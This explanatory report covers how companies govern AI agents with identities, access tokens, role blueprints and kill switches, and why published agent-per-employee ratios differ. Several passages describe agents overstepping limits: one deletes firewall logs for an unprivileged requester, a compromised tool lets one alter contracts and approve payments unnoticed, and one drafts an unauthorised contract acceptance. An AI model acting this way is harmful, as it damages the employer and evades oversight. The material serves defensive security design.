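# AI agents that outnumber employees, and the identities, role blueprints and kill switches used to govern them

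## What an AI agent is and how it gets access to company systems

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks by calling other systems, with some freedom over the steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code, sort email and process invoices. Some say they have more agents than employees, and software vendors sell them controls to govern those agents. An agent identity gives each agent its own account, separate from any employee's. A role blueprint is a template that sets the properties and permissions of all agents of one type. A kill switch stops an agent in an emergency, usually by removing its access. All three controls act on the series of checks an agent must pass to reach the systems it uses.

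### Agents, chatbots and scripts

A fixed script follows rules that a programmer wrote in advance. A script for invoices might pay every invoice whose number and amount match an open purchase order, and set the rest aside. When a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, the script fails until someone rewrites it. A chatbot built on a language model can handle the new layout, but it only produces an answer, so an employee still has to open the payment system and pay the invoice.

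An AI system is an agent if it acts on decisions that the model makes while it is running, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. For example, an agent can pay an invoice as well as read it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual cycle. The agent passes its instructions to the model, fetches whatever data or tool the model needs next, and returns the result to the model. It often repeats this several times before it acts or replies.

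If an invoice lists 500 boxes and the order lists 450, the agent might look for a delivery note on one run and write to the supplier on another. Agents can take different actions on identical prompts, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Some agents also create other agents to handle parts of a task.

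Agents are useful because they can choose their own actions, but this also makes their access hard to plan. Under the security principle of "least privilege", an account gets only the access its task requires. Booth and colleagues seek public comment on how to set that minimum for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment.

Definitions differ on when a chatbot counts as an agent. South counts a chat interface as an agent once it calls outside tools, while Booth and colleagues exclude systems that merely retrieve documents to improve an answer. One firm could therefore include a chatbot that looks up an order before replying in its inventory of agents, while another firm leaves it out.

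### "AI-native" organizations

An AI-native organization is a company that designs its ordinary work around AI agents, with people directing and checking them. Consultants and vendors often use the phrase. Bain's *What is an AI-native enterprise?* reserves it for organizations that have rebuilt their workflows, data and agents, rather than those that use AI to speed up existing work. Microsoft applies it to start-ups that hand payroll, HR policies and contract review to AI. The World Economic Forum's *Why won't the next decade of business resemble the last century?* uses it for the company of the future, which it acknowledges nobody has fully defined yet.

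McKinsey's *The seven operating truths of AI-native companies* draws on interviews at 15 companies, from four-person start-ups to global platforms. Within a few months, leaders at these companies went from describing AI as a personal assistant to describing agents as coworkers with names, Slack accounts and places on shared task boards. At one financial technology firm, ten specialized agents work simultaneously on each product idea that passes a first review. Microsoft has proposed a metric for managing such workplaces, the "human-agent ratio", and expects every employee to become an "agent boss".

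Bain and McKinsey sell advice on this kind of reorganization and Microsoft sells the software, so the label is partly a sales term. Most organizations are still far from it, according to McKinsey. In its global survey, 88 percent used AI in at least one business function, but only about 1 percent considered themselves fully mature, and roughly two-thirds had not yet taken AI beyond isolated pilots.

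### One payment, step by step

A hypothetical company has 200 employees and 40 AI agents that read incoming invoices, match them to purchase orders and pay them. Before making a payment, the payment system has to verify that the software requesting it is authorized to do so.

The quickest way to give all 40 agents access is to share a finance clerk's password with them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with sharing passwords this way. Every program has to store the password, and each gets far more access than it needs for as long as the password lasts. A thief who breaks into any one program gains access to everything the password protects. The company also can't cut off a single program. To stop one misbehaving invoice agent, it would have to change the clerk's password, which would also stop the other 39.

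OAuth, the standard that Hardt edited, replaces the shared password with an access token, a digital pass that lets its holder use a system for a limited time. A separate server issues the token. In a company, that server is normally part of the identity provider, a system such as Microsoft Entra or Okta that checks who is signing in. South recommends that individual business systems leave these checks to the identity provider, so that administrators can set the rules in one place. A payment by one of the invoice agents then works as follows.

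1. An invoice for $4,200 of packaging arrives in the accounts mailbox and triggers agent 17. The agent reads it, finds the matching order and, on the model's decision, moves to pay.
2. Agent 17 contacts the identity provider and presents a credential, such as a certificate or a cryptographic key. The identity provider verifies it. This is authentication, the check that a person or program really is who or what it claims to be.
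3. The identity provider looks up what the company allows agent 17 to do. This is authorization, the decision about which actions an authenticated person or program may take. If the request falls within the agent's permissions, the identity provider issues an access token.
4. The agent sends the payment order to the payment system with the token attached. The payment system checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that it covers payments. Then it pays the supplier.
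5. The identity provider logs the sign-in, and the payment system logs the payment together with the identity on the token.

Hardt defines an access token as a string that stands for a particular scope (what the holder may do) and lifetime. The payment system handles only the token, never the agent's own key. This is convenient, but NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, explains that an ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. A thief who copies agent 17's token out of a log file can use it as the agent could. Newer protocols can tie a token to a key that the thief would also need.

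Tokens expire, or stop working, after a set time, which limits the damage. Okta fixes the lifetime at 60 minutes for access tokens from its built-in server, and Microsoft lets customers set their own lifetime or accept a default. When a token expires, the agent can sign in again or present a refresh token, a second credential used only to get new access tokens. If agent 17 finishes its invoice in two minutes, a 60-minute token leaves 58 minutes of unneeded access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is done.

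Programs had accounts before agents existed. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, for instance the program that backs up a company's files every night. An invoice agent could use one, and South thinks companies will most likely use extended service accounts in the near term, with added details such as the agent's model, provider and version. South judges the traditional kind insufficient because agents come and go quickly and need closer governance than a backup program does. Vendors including Microsoft and Okta now sell identity products built for agents. Official guidance is less far along. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for the project that grew out of the concept paper, includes a summary of the comments received and still lists the project as "Soliciting Comments".

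### Acting for an employee, or under its own authority

In the payment above, agent 17 acted in its own name, but it could have acted on someone else's behalf. OAuth has allowed both since 2012, and the choice determines whose permissions apply and whose name appears in the log.

With delegated access, the agent acts on behalf of a signed-in employee. Suppose a finance clerk asks the agent to pay the packaging invoice. She signs in to the company's finance application, which passes proof of her sign-in to the agent's software. The agent then gets a new token from the identity provider. On Microsoft's platform, that token lists the clerk as its "subject" and the agent as its "actor", so the payment system can record both. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* adds that the employee must consent before an agent can reach her data. The clerk can give the agent only the access she has herself.

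With autonomous access, the agent acts under its own authority and no employee is signed in, as in the overnight invoice run. The token's subject is the agent, and an administrator has granted its permissions beforehand. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* describes an extra step, which is needed because agents on that platform hold no keys of their own. The blueprint presents its credential and receives an intermediate token for one agent, which the agent then exchanges for the token that the payment system accepts.

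An autonomous agent may have more access than the people who send it requests. This creates a weakness that security specialists call the "confused deputy", in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because it has permission to delete files.

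Real deployments mix the two. The same invoice agent may work for a clerk in the afternoon and on its own at night. It may also serve a whole accounts team whose members have different spending limits, and South finds no widely used protocol for that case. A company could give the agent the same rights as the most senior member, but then junior members might use it to exceed their own limits, which is an example of the confused deputy problem. If the agent had only the most junior member's rights, it couldn't pay the larger invoices.

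Many agents use neither method properly and run on borrowed credentials, such as an employee's login or a shared key. NIST describes this as common, especially where agents run on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. If an agent pays an invoice using a clerk's login, the payment still goes through, but the log shows that the clerk paid it. An investigator who later finds that the payment was wrong cannot tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent was responsible.

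### Where the three controls act

The sign-in path can establish which agent sent a payment order and whether that agent may make payments, but not whether the supplier is owed the money. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. These actions set off no alarm because a trusted agent performed them all and the logs look legitimate.

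An agent can also create risk without an attacker. At one company McKinsey interviewed, an agent that read and answered email drafted a reply during a contract negotiation accepting the customer's changes, though the terms still needed work. A worker caught the draft before it was sent. Nothing in McKinsey's account suggests that the agent lacked permission to use the mailbox.

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action. On a strict reading, the 40 invoice agents should prepare payments and leave the final step to an employee. A company that lets them pay without that step relies heavily on the controls along the path.

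Agent identity is used in the second step, sign-in. If agent 17 has its own account, the identity provider can distinguish it from the clerk and the other 39 agents, and its actions can be logged under its own name. The role blueprint is used in the third step, permission. An administrator can set one rule for all 40 invoice agents that lets them read orders and create payments but not add new suppliers. Microsoft's blueprints also let an administrator disable every agent of one kind in a single action, so they can serve as an emergency control too.

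To cut off agent 17, the kill switch can make the identity provider stop issuing it new tokens, and can try to cancel the token it already holds, which is called revocation. Revocation is harder because, as Hardt explains, a token may contain its own permissions and a signature, which let a payment system verify it without contacting the identity provider. If agent 17 receives a one-hour token at 9:00 and an administrator disables the agent at 9:05, a payment system that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the agent's payment orders until 10:00.

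## How many agents per employee companies report

The hypothetical company with 40 invoice agents and 200 employees has one agent for every five employees. Real organizations report from less than one agent per 250 employees to more than two per employee, and one research firm puts the figure for a group of mid-sized businesses at 144 agents per employee. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they count as an agent.

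### Where the ratio comes from

Microsoft introduced its "human-agent ratio" in the 2025 Work Trend Index, an annual report on office work, as a balance for managers to find. The company expected the right ratio to vary by task, process and industry, and warned that a badly chosen one could overwhelm employees or waste some of the value of AI. In its example, a data scientist on a large project used three agents, which collected new research each day, helped with statistical analysis and drafted briefs.

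At least one employer, the Canadian bank BMO, now assesses its staff using a similar figure, the number of agents each employee uses (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, *Rise of AI managers*, 2025). "It doesn't allow any of us to hide anymore," said Kristin Milchanowski, the bank's chief AI and data officer. BMO's metric differs from a company-wide count because it measures use. An agent shared by 50 people adds 50 to the total of their individual figures but only one to the bank's inventory.

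### ClickUp

ClickUp sells AI agents and software for managing projects and documents. *Outnumbered* (Lazzaro, 2026), a Fortune article published on 18 May, reported that the company had about 3,000 internal agents and 1,300 employees. It called this roughly 3:1, but the two figures give about 2.3:1.

The agents do recurring jobs in every department. One of them, Wall-E, coordinates speakers and schedules for webinars, and the marketer who built it says it let her go from one webinar a month to six. Another reads chief executive Zeb Evans's email, chat threads and project dashboards and sends him a newspaper-style digest. Employees have personal assistants as well as shared agents, and the article doesn't break down the 3,000 by type. If every employee had one assistant and ClickUp counted them all, the remaining 1,700 agents would be shared, or 1.3 per employee.

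ClickUp keeps an "agent org chart" that lists each agent by name alongside the person who owns it. The owner is responsible for making sure the agent works as intended, and the agent messages the owner when it needs information. The chart also shows what each agent costs to run. Evans used it to find an agent that cost $9 per run, which he thought was worth watching but not urgent because it rarely ran.

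According to Evans, ClickUp's agents can't delete anything or merge code into the live product. Lazzaro doesn't describe how the company enforces this. It could use the agents' permissions or their written instructions, which are easier to get wrong. For example, Wall-E once treated confirming a webinar moderator as an emergency and alerted several employees, because its owner had told it that the task was important.

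The rounded figure of 3:1 became accurate within days. ClickUp laid off about 286 people, or 22 percent of its staff, according to Carey in *ClickUp Cuts 22% of Its Workforce and Dangles $1 Million Salaries*. Jungco (2026), in *ClickUp Cuts 22% of Staff as CEO Pushes AI-First ‘100x Org’ Model*, dated the cuts to the week before 26 May. With about 1,014 employees left, the same 3,000 agents come to almost exactly 3:1, more than a quarter above the ratio before the layoffs.

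### Microsoft

In March 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust* reported a far larger count, more than 500,000 agents across the company. Microsoft employed 121,000 people in the United States and 102,000 elsewhere at the end of June, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft product R&D jobs decline for second straight year, new filing shows*. This works out to about 2.2 agents per employee, close to ClickUp's ratio before the layoffs.

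According to the same announcement, the agents produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees over 28 days, or about one a day for every three or four people. Even if each response came from a different agent, only about 13 percent of the 500,000 agents would have answered anyone on an average day. The true share is probably lower, because popular agents answer many people. Some agents may also work in the background without replying to employees, and the response count would not include them.

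The count is high partly because of how Microsoft collects it. Its Agent 365 registry automatically gathers records of agents from Microsoft 365 Copilot, SharePoint, Teams, other Microsoft tools and outside platforms, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Administrators use the registry to find ownerless, unused or duplicate agents, which presumably remain in the total until someone removes them. The total also includes employees' own agents, which Microsoft treats like any other app a user owns and deletes when the employee leaves.

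Each agent adds one to the total, whether it is heavily used or abandoned. Cowork, one of Microsoft's newest agents, counts as one agent even though it had 58,000 active users when administrators analyzed its sessions.

Before it began using the registry fully, Microsoft said it had more than 100,000 agents on its own systems. The later figure is at least five times as high, but it covers agents the company has "visibility into", so some of the increase may come from better detection.

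Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft Hits 40 Million AI Agents*, compared 40 million agents in Microsoft's ecosystem with 30 million seats sold for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and concluded that agents had passed one-to-one. But a seat is a license for one user, and many employees at Microsoft's customers have no Copilot license, so dividing by all employees would give a lower ratio. Robinson also thinks that many of the agents are probably very simple.

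### Companies with one agent, and founders with hundreds

The number of agents a company has depends on software design as much as on the amount of work. Sentry, which makes tools for finding software errors, built a single agent, Junior, that handles any task in the company that isn't highly confidential. Junior contributes more code changes than any employee. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes on a November 2026 talk about Junior by Sentry co-founder David Cramer, who advises against giving agents separate roles. Sentry has close to zero agents per employee, even though it relies heavily on AI.

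Clement Pang, another speaker at the event, takes the opposite approach with Intent, an open-source system for running many agents. Intent gives agents specialized roles, much as a company does with employees. One product-manager agent questions the user to write a specification, while a second only criticizes it. Intent can also replace a long-running agent with a fresh one after the two exchange information. A company that counted every agent created would record two agents for one continuous job.

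Very small companies can reach high ratios easily because they have so few employees. One additional agent raises the ratio by 0.2 in a company of five people, while McKinsey, with 40,000 people, would need 8,000 more agents for the same increase. Koetsier (2026), in *He runs 100s of AI agents … here's how*, interviewed Steve Ancheta, the founder of the start-up Zig.ai, about working with hundreds of agents. Hundreds of agents for one person is a ratio of at least 200:1, but it describes how a founder works more than it describes a company's workforce.

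### McKinsey and the banks

McKinsey gave two counts in January 2026, both below one agent per person. On a Harvard Business Review podcast, its chief executive, Bob Sternfels, said the firm had a staff of 60,000, made up of 40,000 humans and 20,000 agents. *What can we learn about implementing digital agents in our organisations* (Kent, 2026) quotes him as adding that the firm had 3,000 agents a little over a year and a half earlier. International Business Times UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that Sternfels raised the figure to about 25,000 at the CES technology show, and that a company representative confirmed it to Business Insider. The higher figure works out to about 0.6 agents per human employee.

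Sternfels's total of 60,000 adds agents and people together, so a small agent that formats slides counts as much as a consultant who leads a project.

Ratios for single projects can be much higher. McKinsey describes a bank that set up 100 agents to modernize its older software, with five people supervising them, a ratio of 20:1. The bank's company-wide ratio would be far lower, because a large bank employs thousands of people who don't work on such a project.

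BNY, a New York bank, uses the strictest definition among these organizations. It has nearly 140 "digital employees", according to Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*. Each combines multiple agents and has login credentials, an employee number and a human supervisor who assigns tasks and reviews the output. The bank's first digital employee for payments had one task. It read the address on a cross-border payment, worked out whether "York" was in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Australia, and submitted a corrected payment for a person to review. This cut each check from five or six minutes to under 30 seconds.

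Tens of thousands of BNY employees, roughly half the workforce, have Copilot licenses. The bank must therefore employ at least 40,000 people, so it has at most one digital employee for every 285 of them. BNY puts each AI project through sixteen review steps before using it. A looser definition of a digital employee would raise the ratio. About 2,300 employees have completed the bank's AI training course, which requires each participant to build a working prototype, and an inventory like Microsoft's might include many of those prototypes.

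Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* reports that BNY had more than 130 digital employees in production, up from 70 less than a year earlier. First Abu Dhabi Bank reports fewer agents, with 18 in production across trade operations, customer service and finance, according to Technology Magazine (2026). The magazine links those 18 to a doubling of processing capacity, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean the agents do little.

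### Forecasts from Nvidia and ServiceNow

Nvidia's often-quoted ratio of 100 agents per employee is a forecast for 2036. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that in ten years the company would "hopefully" have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million agents. *Jensen Huang just painted the most bold image of AI's future* (Angelo, 2026) puts Nvidia's workforce at the time at 42,000 but gives no current number of agents, so readers can't tell how much growth the forecast requires.

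According to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia workforce to be dominated by AI agents in a decade* (2026), Huang argued that agents would shorten a month of work to 30 minutes. He expected employees to have no less to do, because engineers would get results back almost at once and end up doing more.

Kobie (2026) reported in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* on 3 December that Bill McDermott, chief executive of the business software company ServiceNow, had predicted 2.5 agents for every human in the near future. ServiceNow had 29,187 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so that ratio would mean about 73,000 agents there.

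Kobie's article also says that AI agents let ServiceNow reduce headcount by 6,000 jobs, all of which were jobs the company never filled. McDermott reasoned that ordinary growth would have required 6,000 new hires this year, on top of 3,500 people who joined through acquisitions. Headcount would have risen by 9,500, but it stayed flat while revenue grew as fast as the year before.

Kobie questions the 6,000 figure. ServiceNow grew by fewer than 3,000 people between 2024 and 2025, and its workforce has never grown by 6,000 in a single year. If 3,500 people arrived through acquisitions and headcount didn't change, about 3,500 more people left than the company hired by other means. McDermott says that AI caused no layoffs at ServiceNow, but his figures can't show how many departing employees it would have replaced without agents.

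### Techaisle's 144:1

The highest ratio for companies operating today comes from Techaisle, a research firm that studies small and mid-sized businesses. Its article *144 AI Agents Per Human Employee* reports 144 agents per employee at midmarket companies and 59 at small businesses. Both figures cover only companies that have built their own systems of agents. Techaisle says the figures don't describe the average small or mid-sized business, and that most are still struggling with pilots.

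Techaisle also counts agents that no longer exist. In its example, signing up a new business customer triggers five agents, one each to verify the customer, provide licenses, look up the risk of losing the account, assemble welcome materials and update the ledger. Each agent ends when its task is done but still counts toward the total. A company that signed up 20 customers would have created 100 agents, even if no more than five ever ran at once.

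The total therefore depends on how long Techaisle counts for, which the article describes only as "a typical operating period". If the period is one working day, the ratio means 144 new agents per employee per day. If it is a month of 21 working days, the figure is about seven a day, or fewer than two runs of the five-agent process. If it is a year, the figure is less than one a day.

The article describes the source as Techaisle's own 2026 research on small and midmarket firms. It doesn't give the number of respondents, the response rate or the share of firms that qualified as advanced, or state whether 144 is a mean or a median. If it is a mean, a few companies with very large numbers of short-lived agents could have raised it well above the typical firm's count.

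Techaisle attributes the gap between the two groups to the work their agents do. Midmarket firms use agents to link old systems that don't communicate, while small businesses use them for work that nobody had time to do. The counting method probably widens the gap, because a process that crosses more systems needs more steps, and a company that creates an agent for each step will report more agents for the same job.

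### One workload, several ratios

Suppose the hypothetical company with 200 employees replaces its 40 permanent invoice agents with short-lived ones. It now creates 30,000 agents a day, and each runs for two minutes. The company could report any of the following ratios.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Agents per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Agents created in a day | 30,000 ÷ 200 | 150 |
| Agents running at once, on average | 30,000 × 2 ÷ 1,440 minutes = 42, then 42 ÷ 200 | About 0.2 |
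| Agent hours compared with human hours | 1,000 ÷ 1,600 | About 0.6 |

The second row spreads the agents evenly over 24 hours. If they all ran during an eight-hour working day, about 125 would be running at once, or 0.6 per employee. In the third row, agent hours are the total running time of all agents. The 30,000 agents run for a total of 60,000 minutes, or 1,000 hours, while the 200 employees work eight hours each.

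Before the change, the company had 40 agents and a ratio of 0.2:1. If those 40 ran around the clock, they logged 960 agent hours a day, almost the same as the 30,000 short-lived agents log now. The reported ratio could therefore jump to 150:1 with hardly any change in total agent hours.

Only the number of agents created grows with the period counted. Over a five-day week the company would create 150,000 agents, or 750 per employee, but the other two ratios would not change. The company could also double the number created by splitting each two-minute task between two one-minute agents. If it counted types of agent instead, and all 30,000 daily agents came from ten role blueprints, it might report ten agents and a ratio of 0.05:1.

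The ratio of agents to employees is higher in hours worked than in headcount if the agents never stop. Huang expects Nvidia's 7.5 million agents to work around the clock. Taken literally, that is 180 million agent hours a day against 600,000 human hours, or 300:1, compared with 100:1 by headcount.

The best measure depends on the decision a company has to make. The number of agents created matters to administrators of an identity provider, which has to set up and remove an account for each one. The number running at once shows how many agents someone may have to stop in an emergency. Agent hours come closest to measuring workload, but they don't measure output. If a faster model processes the same invoices in half the time, agent hours fall by half, but the company still pays the same number of suppliers. Anthropic has measured agent hours, but the companies above published only numbers of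 agents.

### Machine accounts are not agents

Security vendors often quote a ratio of machine accounts to employees, which readers can easily mistake for a ratio of agents to employees. The ratio counts all the accounts and credentials that software uses, including service accounts, web server certificates and the keys that programs use to call one another. A company with 200 employees and 2,000 of these would have a ratio of 10:1 before it bought its first agent.

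How much agents change this ratio depends on how they sign in. If each of the 40 invoice agents has separate keys for three systems, the company gains 120 credentials. It gains one if they all share a key, and none if they all use the finance clerk's login. A large number of machine credentials can still be a security problem, but it can't be used to estimate how many agents a company runs.

### How common multi-agent use is

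Companies like ClickUp were a small minority in early 2026. Lazzaro cites KPMG's first-quarter survey, in which 22 percent of businesses were exploring agents, 14 percent were deploying them, and only 9 percent were coordinating multiple agents across workflows. McKinsey's November 2025 survey, which Angelo cites, has a higher figure, 62 percent, but that includes every organization that was at least experimenting with agents. The technology is moving fast, so the shares have probably risen since these surveys.

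### Who benefits from a high number

Most of the organizations that publish or predict high ratios sell products that would be in greater demand if agents became common. ClickUp sells the same kind of agents it uses internally. Nvidia sells the chips that agents run on, and Huang introduced a toolkit for building agents at the conference where he made his forecast. He also expected Nvidia's agents to need many more software licenses, which would benefit software vendors too.

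Microsoft charges $15 per user per month for Agent 365, so a customer with more agents doesn't automatically pay more, but a company that thinks it has thousands of unmanaged agents has a stronger reason to buy a registry. Microsoft's March announcement included both its own count and the research firm IDC's forecast of 1.3 billion agents by 2028. ServiceNow's McDermott made his prediction in an interview where he also said businesses need a kill switch.

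In its article for technology vendors and resellers, Techaisle tells vendors that customers' largest budgets will go to governing agents, and tells resellers that agents are the biggest services opportunity of the decade. Employees can also have reasons to run more agents. BMO's managers can see how many each person uses, and ClickUp has offered salaries of up to $1 million to people who achieve "outsized impact using AI".

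These interests give organizations little reason to define "agent" narrowly or to remove idle agents before announcing a total, but they don't make the counts false.

### Which comparisons are valid

Two companies' agent-to-employee ratios are comparable only if both companies count the same kind of agent over the same period and divide by the number of people in the same category. Published ratios rarely meet all three conditions.

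| Organization | Agents per employee | What adds one to the count |
|---|---|---|
| Techaisle's midmarket firms, 2026 | 144 | Each agent created during an undefined period |
| ClickUp, May 2026 | 2.3, then about 3 after layoffs | An internal agent, with personal and shared agents not separated |
| Microsoft, March 2026 | About 2.2 | An agent visible to the company, whether or not anyone uses it |
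| McKinsey, January 2026 | About 0.6 | Unclear, as Sternfels gave only totals |
| BNY, 2026 | Less than 0.004 | A group of agents with a login, an employee number and a supervisor |

ClickUp's and Microsoft's counts are the closest match, because both appear to cover agents that persist between tasks. But most of Microsoft's agents appear to be idle on a given day, according to its data, and ClickUp has published no equivalent figure. BNY and First Abu Dhabi Bank both count agents in production, but only BNY is known to combine several agents into each unit it counts.

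Comparing a company's own counts over time is safer than comparing companies, provided that it keeps the same definition of an agent. BNY's growth from 70 to more than 130 digital employees probably reflects a real expansion, since each one needs a login and a supervisor. McKinsey's growth from 3,000 to 25,000 agents is harder to interpret without a definition, and Microsoft's fivefold increase partly depends on what its registry could detect.

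Techaisle's figures can be compared only with other totals of agents created over a known period, and the forecasts for Nvidia and ServiceNow don't belong in a ranking of companies today. ClickUp's ratio is more than 600 times BNY's, but that doesn't show which company has handed more of its work to agents.

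## Agent hours and the limits of human attention

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, measures its agents by how long they run. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that the agents directed by the company's employees ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked in August 2026. The researchers think the company could be an early indicator of how AI will change work elsewhere.

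According to Park's (2026) Korean-language summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, the researchers used employment records, logs of AI use, counts of output in several jobs, staff surveys, Slack activity, calendars and interviewers' notes on job candidates. They also interviewed 17 employees.

### What counts as an agent hour

The 6:1 figure covers interactive sessions, which an employee starts and directs. According to Park, the researchers counted the time the model spent generating output and using tools, plus the time of any subagents it created. They left out waits longer than 30 minutes. They calculated human hours by multiplying the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

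A 6:1 ratio means 240 agent hours a week for the average employee, equivalent to six agents running throughout the working day. The research organization reached 19:1, or 760 agent hours per person, equivalent to an average of 4.5 agents running day and night all week. These ratios assume a 40-hour working week. If employees worked 50 hours, 6:1 would become 4.8:1.

According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the 6:1 figure excludes Anthropic's autonomous agents, which run without an employee directing them. The ratio for all agents in August must therefore have been higher, but the published accounts don't give it.

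These accounts also disagree about when agents first logged more hours than employees. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, and 华尔街见闻 both say March 2026, counting interactive and autonomous sessions together. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian article, gives May. That could be when interactive hours alone passed human hours, since they would have done so later than the combined total. March is the better-supported date for all agent hours.

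### How much of the time is waiting

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 percent of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The researchers excluded only waits of more than 30 minutes, so shorter ones appear to count as agent hours. If 80 percent of the six agent hours per human hour was waiting, agents were active for 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 hours per human hour. The same calculation gives 3.8 active hours per human hour for the research organization, if its agents waited for the same share of the time.

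The 1.2:1 ratio is a minimum, because the 80 percent may include long waits that the 6:1 figure leaves out. Suppose that in a 100-minute session the agent works for 20 minutes, spends 40 in short waits and spends 40 in one long wait. The long wait is left out, so 60 minutes count as agent hours, and the agent is active for a third of them. If every session were like this, the active ratio would be 2:1. Subagents raise the ratio further, since several can work during the same minute. If the 6:1 figure included no waiting, the active ratio would also be 6:1.

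Active time is the better measure of how much work agents do. Waiting time still matters for security, because an agent waiting for a reply may hold a valid access token.

### Output and hiring

Output per person rose along with agent hours. Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. Legal staff processed 3.1 times as many contracts, and deals per salesperson rose to 1.7 times the earlier level. Dominguez trusts the commit figure least. An engineer with an agent could easily split one change into several commits.

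Anthropic tripled in size within a year and its revenue surged, so some of these gains might have happened without agents. To separate the effect of agents from that of company growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions, adjusted for differences between individuals and between months, and found that output jumped after adoption.

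The researchers also checked whether the extra code was worse. They compared code an agent wrote with code the same engineer wrote by hand in the same month and directory. Engineers deleted or reverted both kinds at similar rates. The similar rates are reassuring, but they reflect only faults that somebody noticed.

Over the same period, the junior share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, while total technical hiring continued to grow. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said in April that they had reduced hiring because of AI.

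### More output than employees can read

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take each employee to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They counted each token, the unit of text a model produces, as 0.75 words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Lorin Hochstein (2026) gives the results by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*.

| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
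|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The study's main finding is that reading all the output would take even non-technical employees half their working week, but the table shows that this varies by department. An engineer would have to read about 6.4 million words a week. Someone who set aside ten hours for reading could read 83 percent of the output in marketing, 23 percent in finance and about 2 percent in engineering.

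Employees don't need to read everything, since much of an agent's output is likely to be intermediate steps. Checking code or a contract for mistakes, however, is slower than reading at 250 words a minute. The estimate shows that engineers cannot be reading most of what their agents produce, but it doesn't measure how much they need to read to catch serious errors.

Customers who use Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, each user instruction led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take nearly ten minutes to read. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

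Output also rose with the user's expertise in the task, from about 600 words per instruction for novices to 3,200 for experts, so the people best able to spot a mistake have the most to check.

### The work of managing agents

Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work". It includes writing plans for groups of agents, setting up agents to review one another, and building dashboards to monitor them. One employee built an agent that sorts the requests of other agents.

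Meta-work rose from 10 percent of interactive sessions in fall 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny reports the 22 percent as a share of employees' time, which is a different measure because sessions vary in length and employees also do work outside them, such as attending meetings. The median employee now spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago.

The percentages come from an automated classifier run on a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Even if the researchers split the sample evenly between the two periods, the margin of error would be below three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The classifier could have misclassified some sessions, since a one-line summary contains little information.

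Some of the burden comes from agents that can't tell which of their requests are urgent. An engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding. ClickUp's webinar agent made a similar mistake when it alerted several employees about a moderator.

### Criticism of the study

Researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives. The newspaper reported that the company could list on the stock market as soon as November. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said the study reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares. He also pointed out that no outside auditor had assessed the study. Anthropic didn't respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

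Posada's concern is reasonable, because high agent hours are good advertising for Claude. Anthropic published charts and totals without the underlying data, so outsiders can't reproduce the results. But some findings, including the amount of waiting and the volume of unread text, are awkward for a company that sells agents.

The paper acknowledges that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. For example, an engineer might have started using them at the start of a busy project, when commits would have risen anyway. The comparison with the 74 non-adopters can't fully rule this out.

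Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it strange to describe human attention as a "bottleneck". Baker also thought it shortsighted to hire fewer entry-level workers while giving software development to AI. In research now in peer review, Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University found that labor market conditions in occupations exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT launched in 2022. He added that some employers may blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

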